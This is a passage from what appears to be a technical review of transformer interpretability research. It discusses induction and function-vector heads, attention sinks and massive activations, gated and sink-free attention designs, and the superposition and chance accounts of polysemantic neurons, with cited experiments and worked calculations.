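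If μ is 0, copying remains. It also remained in the real networks when the researchers removed one of its disadvantages. In the original data, the matching example showed the same character as the query in different handwriting. When the two images were identical, in-context learning persisted, including in a 12-layer network. The decline of in-context learning thus depended on how well each strategy could eventually perform on the training data.

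### Heads that represent the task

In larger language models, few-shot learning depends more on function-vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as naming a country's capital. To find them, researchers average a head's activation over many prompts with correct example answers, then insert the average into a prompt with shuffled example answers. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.

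Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the others, 5 to 15 per cent overlapped. Yet the top function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. Removing many induction heads would therefore remove some function-vector heads too.

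To separate their effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of all heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task.

| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top induction heads | More harm than removing random heads |
| Top induction heads, sparing the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads | About the same as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters |
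| Top function-vector heads, sparing the top 2 per cent of induction heads | Large fall, further below the induction ablation in larger models |

In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. When the effect was measured by token-loss difference, the order reversed, and removing induction heads did more harm in models with more than 345 million parameters. Olsson and colleagues used that measure, which largely reconciles their results with these.

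In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many strong function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Another possibility is that these heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall only because they divide their attention among more uses. Yin and Steinhardt think this second explanation fits less well with the harm caused by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

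They proposed testing the first idea by suppressing induction heads during training, which is close to what Şahin and colleagues later did. Function-vector heads still developed, so they don't seem to require strong induction heads first. Training may still reuse induction heads when they exist, and one strong prefix-matching head did remain in the altered model.

A function can also move from one layer to another. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks to work out from four examples which of three labelling tasks applied to a new item. Accuracy rose in three stages, to 30–40 per cent, about 75 per cent and then 100 per cent. In the first stage, neither layer used the examples. In the second, the first layer attended to the example labels, which narrowed down the possible tasks. In the third, the first layer combined each item with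 its label, and the second layer attended to the labels instead.

### Turnover in billion-parameter models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) looked for similar changes in three open language models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text, while OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. At every checkpoint, Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the right position at least 50 times as much attention as a typical position elsewhere.

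Xu compared the first set of heads to pass this test with the set that passed at the end, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. It was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. These figures are coarse because the sets are tiny. For example, two shared heads out of seven would give 0.29. OLMo lost no heads, so its 0.33 reflects growth from one head to three. Only Pythia and OLMoE replaced heads, and in OLMoE the scores of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

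Xu ablated the heads that had lost their induction score and measured accuracy on a synthetic induction test to see whether those heads still mattered. Some had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Others had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

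| Heads ablated | When the heads first formed | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: former induction heads, all now sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| OLMoE: all former induction heads | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: one that became a sink | Not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: one that became a duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| OLMoE: one that was always a duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.2 |

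The heads that became sinks no longer affected induction, but the one that became a duplicate-token head still did. Xu argues that finding a token's earlier occurrence is a step within induction, so this head changed roles within the same circuit. But the two-head circuit doesn't need a duplicate-token head, because its induction head finds the match using the output of a previous-token head. The ablations show that duplicate-token heads affect the test results, but not how.

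"Vestiges" is a poor term for the former induction heads in Pythia, because a vestige persists, whereas their old attention pattern has largely gone. Xu also tested only induction, and the heads may lower the loss in some other way as attention sinks. The duplicate-token head in OLMoE is closer to a co-opted part, although it still contributes to the same behaviour.

Induction in the model as a whole is better described as a function that persists while the heads performing it change. Tigges and colleagues found the same pattern in a task where a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Individual heads started and stopped performing parts of the task during training, but the overall method stayed the same. A researcher who only traces the final induction heads back through earlier checkpoints would miss every head that stopped performing induction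 before the end of training. Researchers therefore need to track the behaviour and the heads separately.

### What a synthetic score can miss

The tests could account for much of this apparent turnover. A head that stops attending to the right position in random text may still help with repetition in ordinary text, and a head that scores well may use the information at that position for something other than copying. In the model that Şahin and colleagues trained without a reward for copying, most of the top-scoring heads worked against copying. In OLMoE, one head's induction score fell from 156 to 1, yet removing the head still clearly reduced accuracy. Removing the head that had always been a duplicate-token head, which never scored above 1, reduced accuracy just as much.

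High scores can also arise by chance. Xu scored the heads in Pythia against random positions as well as the correct one. Nearly all the random-position scores were below about 2, but at one checkpoint the highest was 767, while the best genuine induction score was 152. A head that concentrates its attention on one position can score very high if that position happens to be the target.

The ablations are more convincing than the scores, especially for Pythia, where removing the same group of heads at first lowered accuracy by 10 points and later had no effect. However, the ablations also rely on a synthetic test, and the models had become worse at it. Final accuracy was only about 4 to 5 per cent, but it must have been at least 10 per cent when the early heads formed, since removing them then lowered it by more than 10 points. Part of the fall in their effect could therefore be due to accuracy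 having less room to drop. That can't explain the whole difference between heads, since removing other heads still lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points at the end. Other heads may also have compensated for the ones Xu removed.

Scores depend heavily on the test. A similar billion-parameter model scored 93.7 per cent when Şahin and colleagues had it continue a long repeated sequence, whereas Xu repeated a single token and tested whether the model predicted the token that had followed it before. Each of Xu's models also came from a single training run, so what happened to a particular head may be specific to that run. Xu reports that earlier work confirmed the final OLMoE circuit on natural text, but Xu did not run that check on earlier checkpoints. Doing so would show whether the early heads had the same role on natural text as in the synthetic test.

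## Attention sinks and massive activations

Attention sinks, the heads that put most of their attention on the first token, are common in language models, and not only among former induction heads. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a model with 15 billion parameters put 46.7 per cent of its attention on the first token, averaged over all layers, and 83 per cent in one layer. The first token is often only a marker for the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and also reports sinks in BERT, image models and multimodal models, on tokens that carry little information, such as punctuation or patches of background.

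Tokens that act as attention sinks often have massive activations, a few numbers in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations for a short sentence were massive, and they belonged to the first token and to the first full stop or line break.

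To test whether the model depends on these four activations, the researchers overwrote them and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity, while zeroing four ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average over many texts left perplexity at 5.47. The model therefore needs these activations to be large but doesn't use them to carry information about the text. A researcher who had only zeroed them would have concluded that they were vital, and one who had only averaged them would have concluded that they did nothing.

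### Why the attention has to go somewhere

For each token, an attention head computes a score s for every token it can attend to. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Adding up all the weights gives the same sum above and below the line, so they always come to 1. The output of the head is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where vⱼ, the value, is what the head copies from token j. A head that finds nothing relevant in the text still can't give every token a weight of zero. It can leave the residual stream almost unchanged only if the values happen to cancel out, or if nearly all the weight falls on a token whose value is close to zero.

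Suppose the first token's value vector is zero and 99 other tokens have value vectors of length 1. If the first token's score is 10 and the other scores are 0, its attention weight is exp(10) / (exp(10) + 99), or about 0.9955. The output then has a length of at most 0.0045, so the head contributes almost nothing.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token in Llama 3 8B, which acts as an attention sink, had a much smaller value than other tokens. They also trained small models of about 60 million parameters, and counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. In their standard model, 18 per cent of heads did. They then let every head also attend to an extra target that belonged to no token and had a value of zero. No head now had a sink on the first token, 73 per cent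 had one on the new target, and the loss was practically the same. When they gave the new target a large fixed value, the sinks returned to the first token, so in both cases sinks formed where attention disturbed the output least.

Another of their experiments tested whether sinks depend on the attention weights summing to 1. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The sink ratio fell to 0.4 per cent, and the loss was 3.70 instead of 3.73. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their total, so that the weights again summed to 1, the sink ratio rose to 30 per cent.

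### How a massive activation leads to a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the connection between massive activations and attention sinks in Llama and Qwen models. An early layer of neurons adds the huge values to the residual stream. The following layers add much smaller amounts, so the values persist until a layer near the end cancels them by adding their opposites. In seven models, over 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early layers process it the same way in every text.

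Attention layers receive a normalized copy of the residual stream, in which each token's list of d numbers has been divided by its Euclidean length and multiplied by √d. For example, a token might have 4,096 numbers, of which two are 2,600 and −1,500 and the rest are around 0.5. The Euclidean length of this list is about 3,002. After normalization, the two large numbers are about 55 and −32, and the others are about 0.01. Little remains to show which token it was. Attention heads therefore receive nearly the same input from this token in every text, and training can tune them to attend to it.

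Doubling both large numbers would still give 55 and −32, so once massive activations dominate the list, their exact size barely affects the attention heads.

### The case for a function

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep tokens from mixing too much. Every attention layer blends information from several tokens, and after many layers the tokens' representations may become too similar to be useful. The researchers measure mixing by how much a small change to token i before the first layer affects token j after the last. They prove an upper limit on this effect. Apart from a constant, the limit is found by multiplying the attention weights along each route from i to j through the layers, then adding up the products for all routes.

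Sinks make these products smaller. Suppose a model has one head per layer, and every head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token. The other weights then sum to 0.1, so the routes that pass between later tokens in two successive layers contribute at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in total. Routes through the first token contribute nothing, because it can't attend to the tokens after it. This upper limit shows that sinks can restrict mixing, but not that a model without them would mix too much.

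Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Google's Gemma 7B, for instance from "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model's representations when they left out the start marker. But this may be more because Gemma had learned to depend on the marker than because transformers need one. In a small model that they trained with a fixed start marker, removing the marker raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Another small model, trained without a fixed marker, formed sinks on whatever token came first and reached a loss of 2.70.

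In a clearer example of what a sink can do, an attention head in Gemma 7B uses one as the "else" branch of an if-else rule. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it strongly. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, which has the smallest value vector of all the tokens in the example, so the head adds very little.

If sinks limit mixing, they should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention rises from 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 78 per cent at 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models they trained on texts of 128 tokens, but many in those they trained on longer texts.

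The second prediction held up less well in larger models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and found almost the same sink ratio for maximum lengths of 256 and 4,096 tokens (42 and 46 per cent). When they left roughly the first 1,000 positions out of the loss, so that the model learned only from predictions with a long context, the sink ratio fell to 13 per cent. If sinks protect against mixing, they should have become more important under that training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words by taking up attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. On both accounts a sink reduces what a head takes from irrelevant tokens, but the accounts differ on when that is useful.

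Barbero and colleagues also argue that sinks must be important because they are so widespread and nobody designed them. Gould and Lewontin objected to this kind of inference. Nearly all the models in question use softmax, so the sinks could recur for the same reason as Seilacher's shell pattern, whether or not they are useful.

### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) avoids that inference by proving that a certain task can't be solved without a sink. The task resembles what the apostrophe head does. Each sequence begins with a start marker, one randomly chosen later token is the trigger, and the rest are ordinary tokens. All tokens except the marker carry random content. The model must output zero everywhere except at the trigger, where it must output the average of all the content so far, including the trigger's own.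 If the second and third tokens contain 2 and 4 and the fourth is a trigger containing 6, the correct outputs for the four positions are 0, 0, 0 and 4.

The theorem shows that a model with a single softmax attention layer must have an almost complete sink if it solves the task well enough. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every such model whose worst error is at most η gives the start marker, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least 1 − ε of its attention at every position except the trigger.

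The proof assumes, for contradiction, that models could get arbitrarily close to solving the task while still giving, say, 0.1 of their attention to an ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero. By reducing the problem to shorter sequences, Ran-Milo shows that each ordinary token's contribution has to be close to zero, so the contributions can't merely cancel out. A contribution is a weight times a value. If the weight is 0.1 and the contribution is at most 0.001, the value can be at most 0.01. The model must therefore shrink the values of such tokens to almost zero.

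But the model computes values in the same way at the trigger, where its answer must depend on what those tokens contain. Consider two sequences that each consist of the marker, an ordinary token and the same trigger. The ordinary tokens differ in one content number, so the correct answers differ by half as much. Because both ordinary tokens' values are almost zero, the model's answers can differ almost only in how much of the trigger's value they include. That difference lies along one fixed direction, and Ran-Milo chooses which content number differs so that the correct answers differ in another direction. The model must therefore get at least one answer wrong by more than the permitted error, which contradicts the assumption. The start marker causes no such conflict, because the average leaves it out and its value can be zero.

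ReLU attention replaces the softmax weights with max(0, s), scaled by the number of tokens, so all its weights can be zero at once. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer model of this kind that solves the task exactly and never attends to the marker. Small trained models matched the theory, with strong sinks under softmax and none under ReLU.

The theorem applies to every possible setting of the weights, including settings that training would never reach. It therefore guarantees that no training run could find a solution without a sink, whereas a retraining experiment can only show that certain runs failed to find one.

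The theorem also leaves several questions open. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that a sink occurs in at least one layer and at one position, which doesn't explain why sinks occur in half of all heads. The models in the proof have only attention, without layers of ordinary neurons. The theorem concerns the worst error on any sequence, whereas language models are trained to minimise an average loss, so a head that is only approximately correct may be good enough. The theorem doesn't establish how small the error must be before a sink becomes necessary, and it doesn't cover massive activations. Ran-Milo also makes no claim about architectures with gated attention.

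### Removing them by changing the design

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio (per cent) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Additional normalization after each layer | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
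| Bounded function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
| Gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4 | 186 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2 | 316 |
| Gate for each head that ignores the input | 10.1 | 41.3 | 1,884 |

Changing the normalization nearly eliminated massive activations but left the sinks. The model with the bounded function had more sinks than the standard one, still on the first token, so it must have produced them in another way. Massive activations are therefore one way to make a sink, which the standard design happens to favour. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call massive activations an artefact of that design.

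The gates removed the sinks too. A gate multiplies the output of a head by a number between 0 and 1:

gated output = σ(x · w) × output

Here x is the current token's normalized representation, w is a set of learned weights and σ is the sigmoid. If x · w is −5, the gate is about 0.007 and the head contributes almost nothing. As *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the attention weights still sum to 1. The gate only scales what the head adds to the residual stream.

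Perplexity hardly changed, so the sinks seem dispensable, but the results also support the claim that sinks have a function. Sinks disappear when each head has its own switch and mostly survive when the switch is shared or fixed. This would be hard to explain if sinks had nothing to do with switching heads off. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks act as an improvised gate. They call sinks a byproduct because other designs don't need them, which is compatible with the account of the apostrophe head.

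Qiu and colleagues, who introduced this form of gating to large language models, found a similar pattern. In their 15-billion-parameter model, separate gates for each head and channel reduced attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent and the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity also improved, from 6.03 to 5.76. When the researchers restricted the gates to values between 0.5 and 1, so that the gates could no longer switch a head off, perplexity still fell to 5.90, although 45.1 per cent of attention went to the first token. Almost half of the improvement therefore came without removing the sinks. Gates also make attention layers more expressive by adding a nonlinear step between two linear ones, so the improvement doesn't mean that the sinks had been doing harm.

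### Necessary in which architecture?

The conclusions of Ran-Milo and of Sun, Canziani and colleagues can both be right, because the researchers hold different things fixed. Ran-Milo fixes softmax attention and lets the weights vary, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues fix the data and vary the architecture. An ablation also fixes the trained weights.

We can make this explicit by writing the retraining effect of a part P for a given architecture A:

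R(P, A) = lowest loss that A can reach without P − lowest loss that A can reach

For a sink in the trigger task, R is positive if A is a single layer of softmax attention and exactly zero if A is ReLU attention. Because R depends on the architecture as well as the sink, a claim that part of a network is necessary or a byproduct is incomplete unless it names the architectures being compared.

Biologists make the same choice when they decide which features of a body to treat as constraints. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes the blind spot. A vertebrate couldn't see without the gap, but an octopus doesn't need one because its nerve fibres leave from the back of the retina. Explaining the gap requires mentioning both that it lets the nerve out and that the inherited layout makes this necessary. Similarly, explaining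 sinks requires mentioning both that switching a head off is useful and that attention weights must sum to 1.

The best-supported view is that at least some sinks in an ordinary softmax transformer have a selected function. The evidence is weaker that any particular sink has one, or that having so many serves a function. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept softmax but computed the loss only on positions from about 2,000 to 6,000, the sink ratio was 5.8 per cent and perplexity was 10.0. So the number of sinks depends on the training objective as well as the architecture. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires only one sink.

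Massive activations are harder to classify. Standard transformers use them to create attention sinks, and a trained model's performance collapses without them, so training may have favoured them for this role. That role wouldn't explain their enormous size, since normalization removes nearly all the effect of making them larger.

### The role of the optimizer

Attention sinks and massive activations also respond differently to training settings. In the standard 7-billion-parameter model, a learning rate that was too low gave a perplexity of 11.8 and a sink ratio of 18.6 per cent. Doubling the training data lowered perplexity to 9.5 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3 per cent, while the largest activation fell by half, to 1,848. Removing weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275, but produced fewer sinks and slightly worse perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks,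 unlike the size of massive activations, are a sign of healthy training.

Sinks may be a sign of healthy training without causing it, and more sinks don't always mean a better model. In the researchers' own results, keeping the learning rate high until the end increased the sink ratio to 56.8 per cent but worsened perplexity to 10.7. Gu and colleagues found that stronger weight decay raised the sink ratio from 15 to 41 per cent while the loss rose from 3.72 to 3.80. However, weight decay tends to remove vestiges, so this increase is evidence that sinks are not left over from early training.

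Much of the size of massive activations may come from Adam, the family of optimizers most developers use for transformers. Adam gives every weight its own step size, based on its recent gradients, so its updates depend on the network's coordinate system. *S2D* (2026) reviews evidence that networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent have far fewer extreme activations, and that extreme activations also disappear when Adam's updates no longer favour the network's own coordinates. The paper calls extreme magnitudes mainly an artefact of optimization. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested a version of Adam that works in rotated coordinates, together with a modified softmax whose weights can sum to less than 1. Extreme activations shrank, the maximum share of attention on the first token fell from as much as 64.8 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent, and perplexity did not change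 significantly. The modified softmax alone was enough to remove the sinks.

Rotating an activation vector can make a large activation look smaller without making it less important. A value of 2,600 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates becomes about 41 in each, but the vector's Euclidean norm stays the same. Researchers checking whether a massive activation has really gone should therefore measure the vector's norm as well as its largest entry.

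### Do designs without sinks work at scale?

If some sink-free designs fail in large models, sinks may be more useful than experiments on small ones indicate. The sigmoid attention that worked slightly better than softmax at 60 million parameters was slightly worse at 1 billion, with a loss of 3.10 against 3.07. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, however, gated attention improved a model with 1.7 billion parameters even after 3.5 trillion training tokens. Gated and ungated models performed almost equally on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the length they had been trained for. After the researchers extended both to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long-context ability and the ungated one 31.7. The researchers suggest that the ungated model relied on sinks that didn't adapt to the change.

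Another replacement for softmax, Softpick, gives irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero and doesn't require the weights to sum to 1. It removes sinks, but its advantages fade as models grow. In *Underscoring the Problem*, Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026) tested whether models could repeat a passkey from earlier in a text of about 1,000 tokens. A Softpick model with 130 million parameters succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time, but one with 230 million never did. This is partly because tokens with negative scores receive no weight but still add to the denominator of the other tokens' weights, so a long text dilutes the attention on relevant tokens. When the researchers kept Softpick's formula but changed how they calculated its gradient, the larger model succeeded every time at that length. They trained only one model of each kind and size, so chance may explain some of the difference. But the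 result suggests that the failure came from how Softpick scales attention, not from the lack of sinks.

The largest test so far is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026), 69 of its 93 layers use attention without softmax and the other 24 use gated attention. Its developers have published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. The scores suggest that a very large model can work well with this design, but they don't show whether Kimi K3 has no sinks or has formed them in some other way. Rizwan and colleagues' experiments can't answer this question, because their models had only about a million parameters, and gating did not remove sinks at that size. They have published a protocol for measuring sinks in Kimi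 K3, with success criteria fixed in advance, but have not yet carried it out.

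## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. According to the best-known account, these neurons lower the loss. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) propose that a network with more useful features than neurons stores the features in overlapping directions, an arrangement they call superposition. On a rival account, features can end up on the same neuron by chance, even when the network has more neurons than it needs.

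### How sharing can lower the loss

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data, so they knew exactly what the features were. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The loss is the average of

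Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

A network with two equally important input features but only one hidden number can keep one feature and drop the other, with W = [1, 0], or store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. In the second case, the hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, the outputs before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns −0.8 into 0, so both outputs are correct. The network makes an error only when both features are active. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.3 come out as 0.5 and 0.

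Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. If the network drops one feature and always outputs that feature's average value, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both without using b, the expected loss is p²/3. When p is 0.1, the loss is 0.031 for dropping a feature and 0.003 for storing both. When p is 0.9, the losses are 0.098 and 0.27. Storing both gives the lower loss until p reaches 4/7, and dropping one does above that. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly abrupt switch in trained networks as they varied sparsity and importance.

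Without the ReLU, one active feature would be enough to cause an error in the other's output, and a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. Sparsity also matters in a model with a quadratic loss that Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) studied in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. In that model, sharing can be optimal if a feature's kurtosis (its average fourth power divided by the square of its average second power) exceeds 3. A feature that is 1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it meets this condition only if it is active less than a third of the time.

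Elhage and colleagues removed superposition by adding an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute activations, but the loss rose. So in these networks, sharing has a selected function. They also point out that reducing superposition slightly should barely raise the loss, because the slope of the loss is zero at a minimum. If the increase in loss grows with the square of the reduction, removing a tenth of the superposition raises the loss only a hundredth as much as removing all of it. The same reasoning applies to any suppression experiment, including the moderate penalties on class selectivity, so a small reduction that does no harm is weak evidence that a structure is a byproduct.

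A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features by the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. For superposition, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore require that the directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover each feature. Recovering more features than the layer has dimensions would show that the layer represents more features than it could place at right angles, which a list of what each neuron responds to doesn't show.

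### How sharing can arise by chance

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) give the rival account. They modified the toy model to have at least as many neurons as features, no constants b, and an L1 penalty of strength λ on the activations. Exactly one feature was active in each training example.

Such a network can represent each feature with its own neuron. It can also represent two features with one neuron, using weights of 1 and −1, and the ReLU then separates them perfectly, as in the example above. Both solutions reconstruct every training example and have the same penalty, so they have the same loss.

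*Incidental polysemanticity*, the group's preliminary report, explains how training arrives at the shared solution:

1. The weights start at random values, so every feature begins with a slightly larger weight on one neuron than on the others.
2. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them at the same rate. Apart from a constant, and ignoring interference, a weight of size w grows at the rate (1 − q)w − λ, where q is the sum of the feature's squared weights. If q is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, a weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02 and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As q approaches 1, more weights shrink, until only the largest remains.
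3. Two features sometimes have their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the ReLU removes the interference and nothing pushes the features apart. If they have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses its weight on that neuron.

Noise during training can have the same effect as the L1 penalty. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that noise adds implicit terms to the loss that make neurons fire sparsely. A network could therefore develop shared neurons without an L1 penalty.

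### Counting the collisions

By symmetry, any two features have a probability of 1/m of starting with their largest weight on the same neuron. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1)/2m ≈ n²/2m

About half of these involve opposite signs, which gives roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons. The table shows the prediction for 256 features.

| Neurons | Expected collisions | Expected polysemantic neurons |
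|---|---|---|
| 256 | 127.5 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 31.9 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8.0 | 4 |
| 65,536 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in inverse proportion to the total number of neurons, as predicted, and the predicted factor of ¼ seemed fairly accurate. Chance collisions become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, so a layer with 1,000 features would need about a million neurons.

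This calculation is a null model for sharing, like Lande's for brain size. It is hard to apply to a real network because nobody knows how many features the network has.

The result may also depend on the unusual training data. In a comment on the report, a reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were sometimes active together. The researchers agreed that this needed testing, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

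The two-feature example suggests that sharing could persist even then. If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time (p = 0.01), using a shared neuron instead of two separate ones raises the loss by only p²/3, or about 0.00003. To separate the features gradually, training would have to give one of them a small weight ε on an unused neuron. This raises the L1 penalty in proportion to ε but reduces the interference only in proportion to ε². Gradient descent could therefore leave the features together even if separating them completely would lower the loss, in which case the sharing would be a byproduct that slightly raises the loss.

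### What the two accounts predict

| Change | If sharing saves space | If sharing arises by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the layer | Sharing ends once every feature can have its own neuron | Sharing falls gradually, until m is about n² |
| Change the initialization | Different features may share, but the total stays about the same | Sharing can decrease without raising the loss |
| Remove the L1 penalty | Sharing stays or increases | A feature's largest weight no longer displaces the others |

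Lecomte and colleagues' experiments support the chance account of widening, at least in their model. The best evidence on initialization comes from an earlier study by Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022). They compressed 512 sparse features into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover them. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of its total response to the features presented one at a time.

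Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but ranged from mostly polysemantic to mostly monosemantic. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two. Starting the neurons' biases (constants added to their inputs) at around −1 instead of 0 made the networks highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested. Their loss was also slightly lower, so most of the polysemanticity in the other networks was unnecessary.

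However, Jermyn and colleagues' neurons probably became polysemantic through a different mechanism from the one Lecomte and colleagues describe. Lecomte and colleagues' collisions usually put two features on a neuron, whereas most of Jermyn and colleagues' polysemantic neurons responded to most features. Even their most monosemantic networks kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, which helped adjust the outputs for interference in the compressed input. These neurons therefore seem to have a function, even though the layer had twice as many neurons as features. In a harder task that required absolute values, more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, but a negative starting bias was not enough to produce them reliably.

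Removing the L1 penalty is a poor test, because the penalty has opposite effects in the two toy models. The penalty removes superposition when features outnumber dimensions, but when neurons are plentiful it concentrates each feature on one neuron, which makes collisions possible. Lecomte and colleagues expect that without the penalty their network could rotate all its feature directions freely, which would make nearly every neuron polysemantic even if no features interfered. A researcher would have to measure the angles between features instead of counting polysemantic neurons.

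Another test is whether the same features share neurons in different networks. Elhage and colleagues found that features that rarely occur together tend to interfere with each other, so networks trained on similar data should often combine the same ones. If features shared neurons by chance, the combinations should differ from run to run. *Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, have some of the same interference between unrelated features, and that these patterns carry over to larger models. Random initialization alone does not easily explain this.

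Differences between runs would be less informative. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) points out that networks that store the same features in superposition will still mix them differently across neurons if they start from different weights.

### Evidence from larger models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that toy networks with more superposition had a lower loss than others of the same width. They used weight decay to control how many of up to 10,240 features each network stored. Strong decay left little more than one feature per dimension, while reversing the decay, so that it pushed each feature's vector towards length 1, produced strong superposition. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly inversely proportional to width for many distributions of feature frequency.

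They then examined four families of language models with up to 70 billion parameters, treating each vocabulary token as a feature. The average squared overlap between the tokens' output directions was roughly proportional to 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^−0.91, close to the toy model's m^−1.

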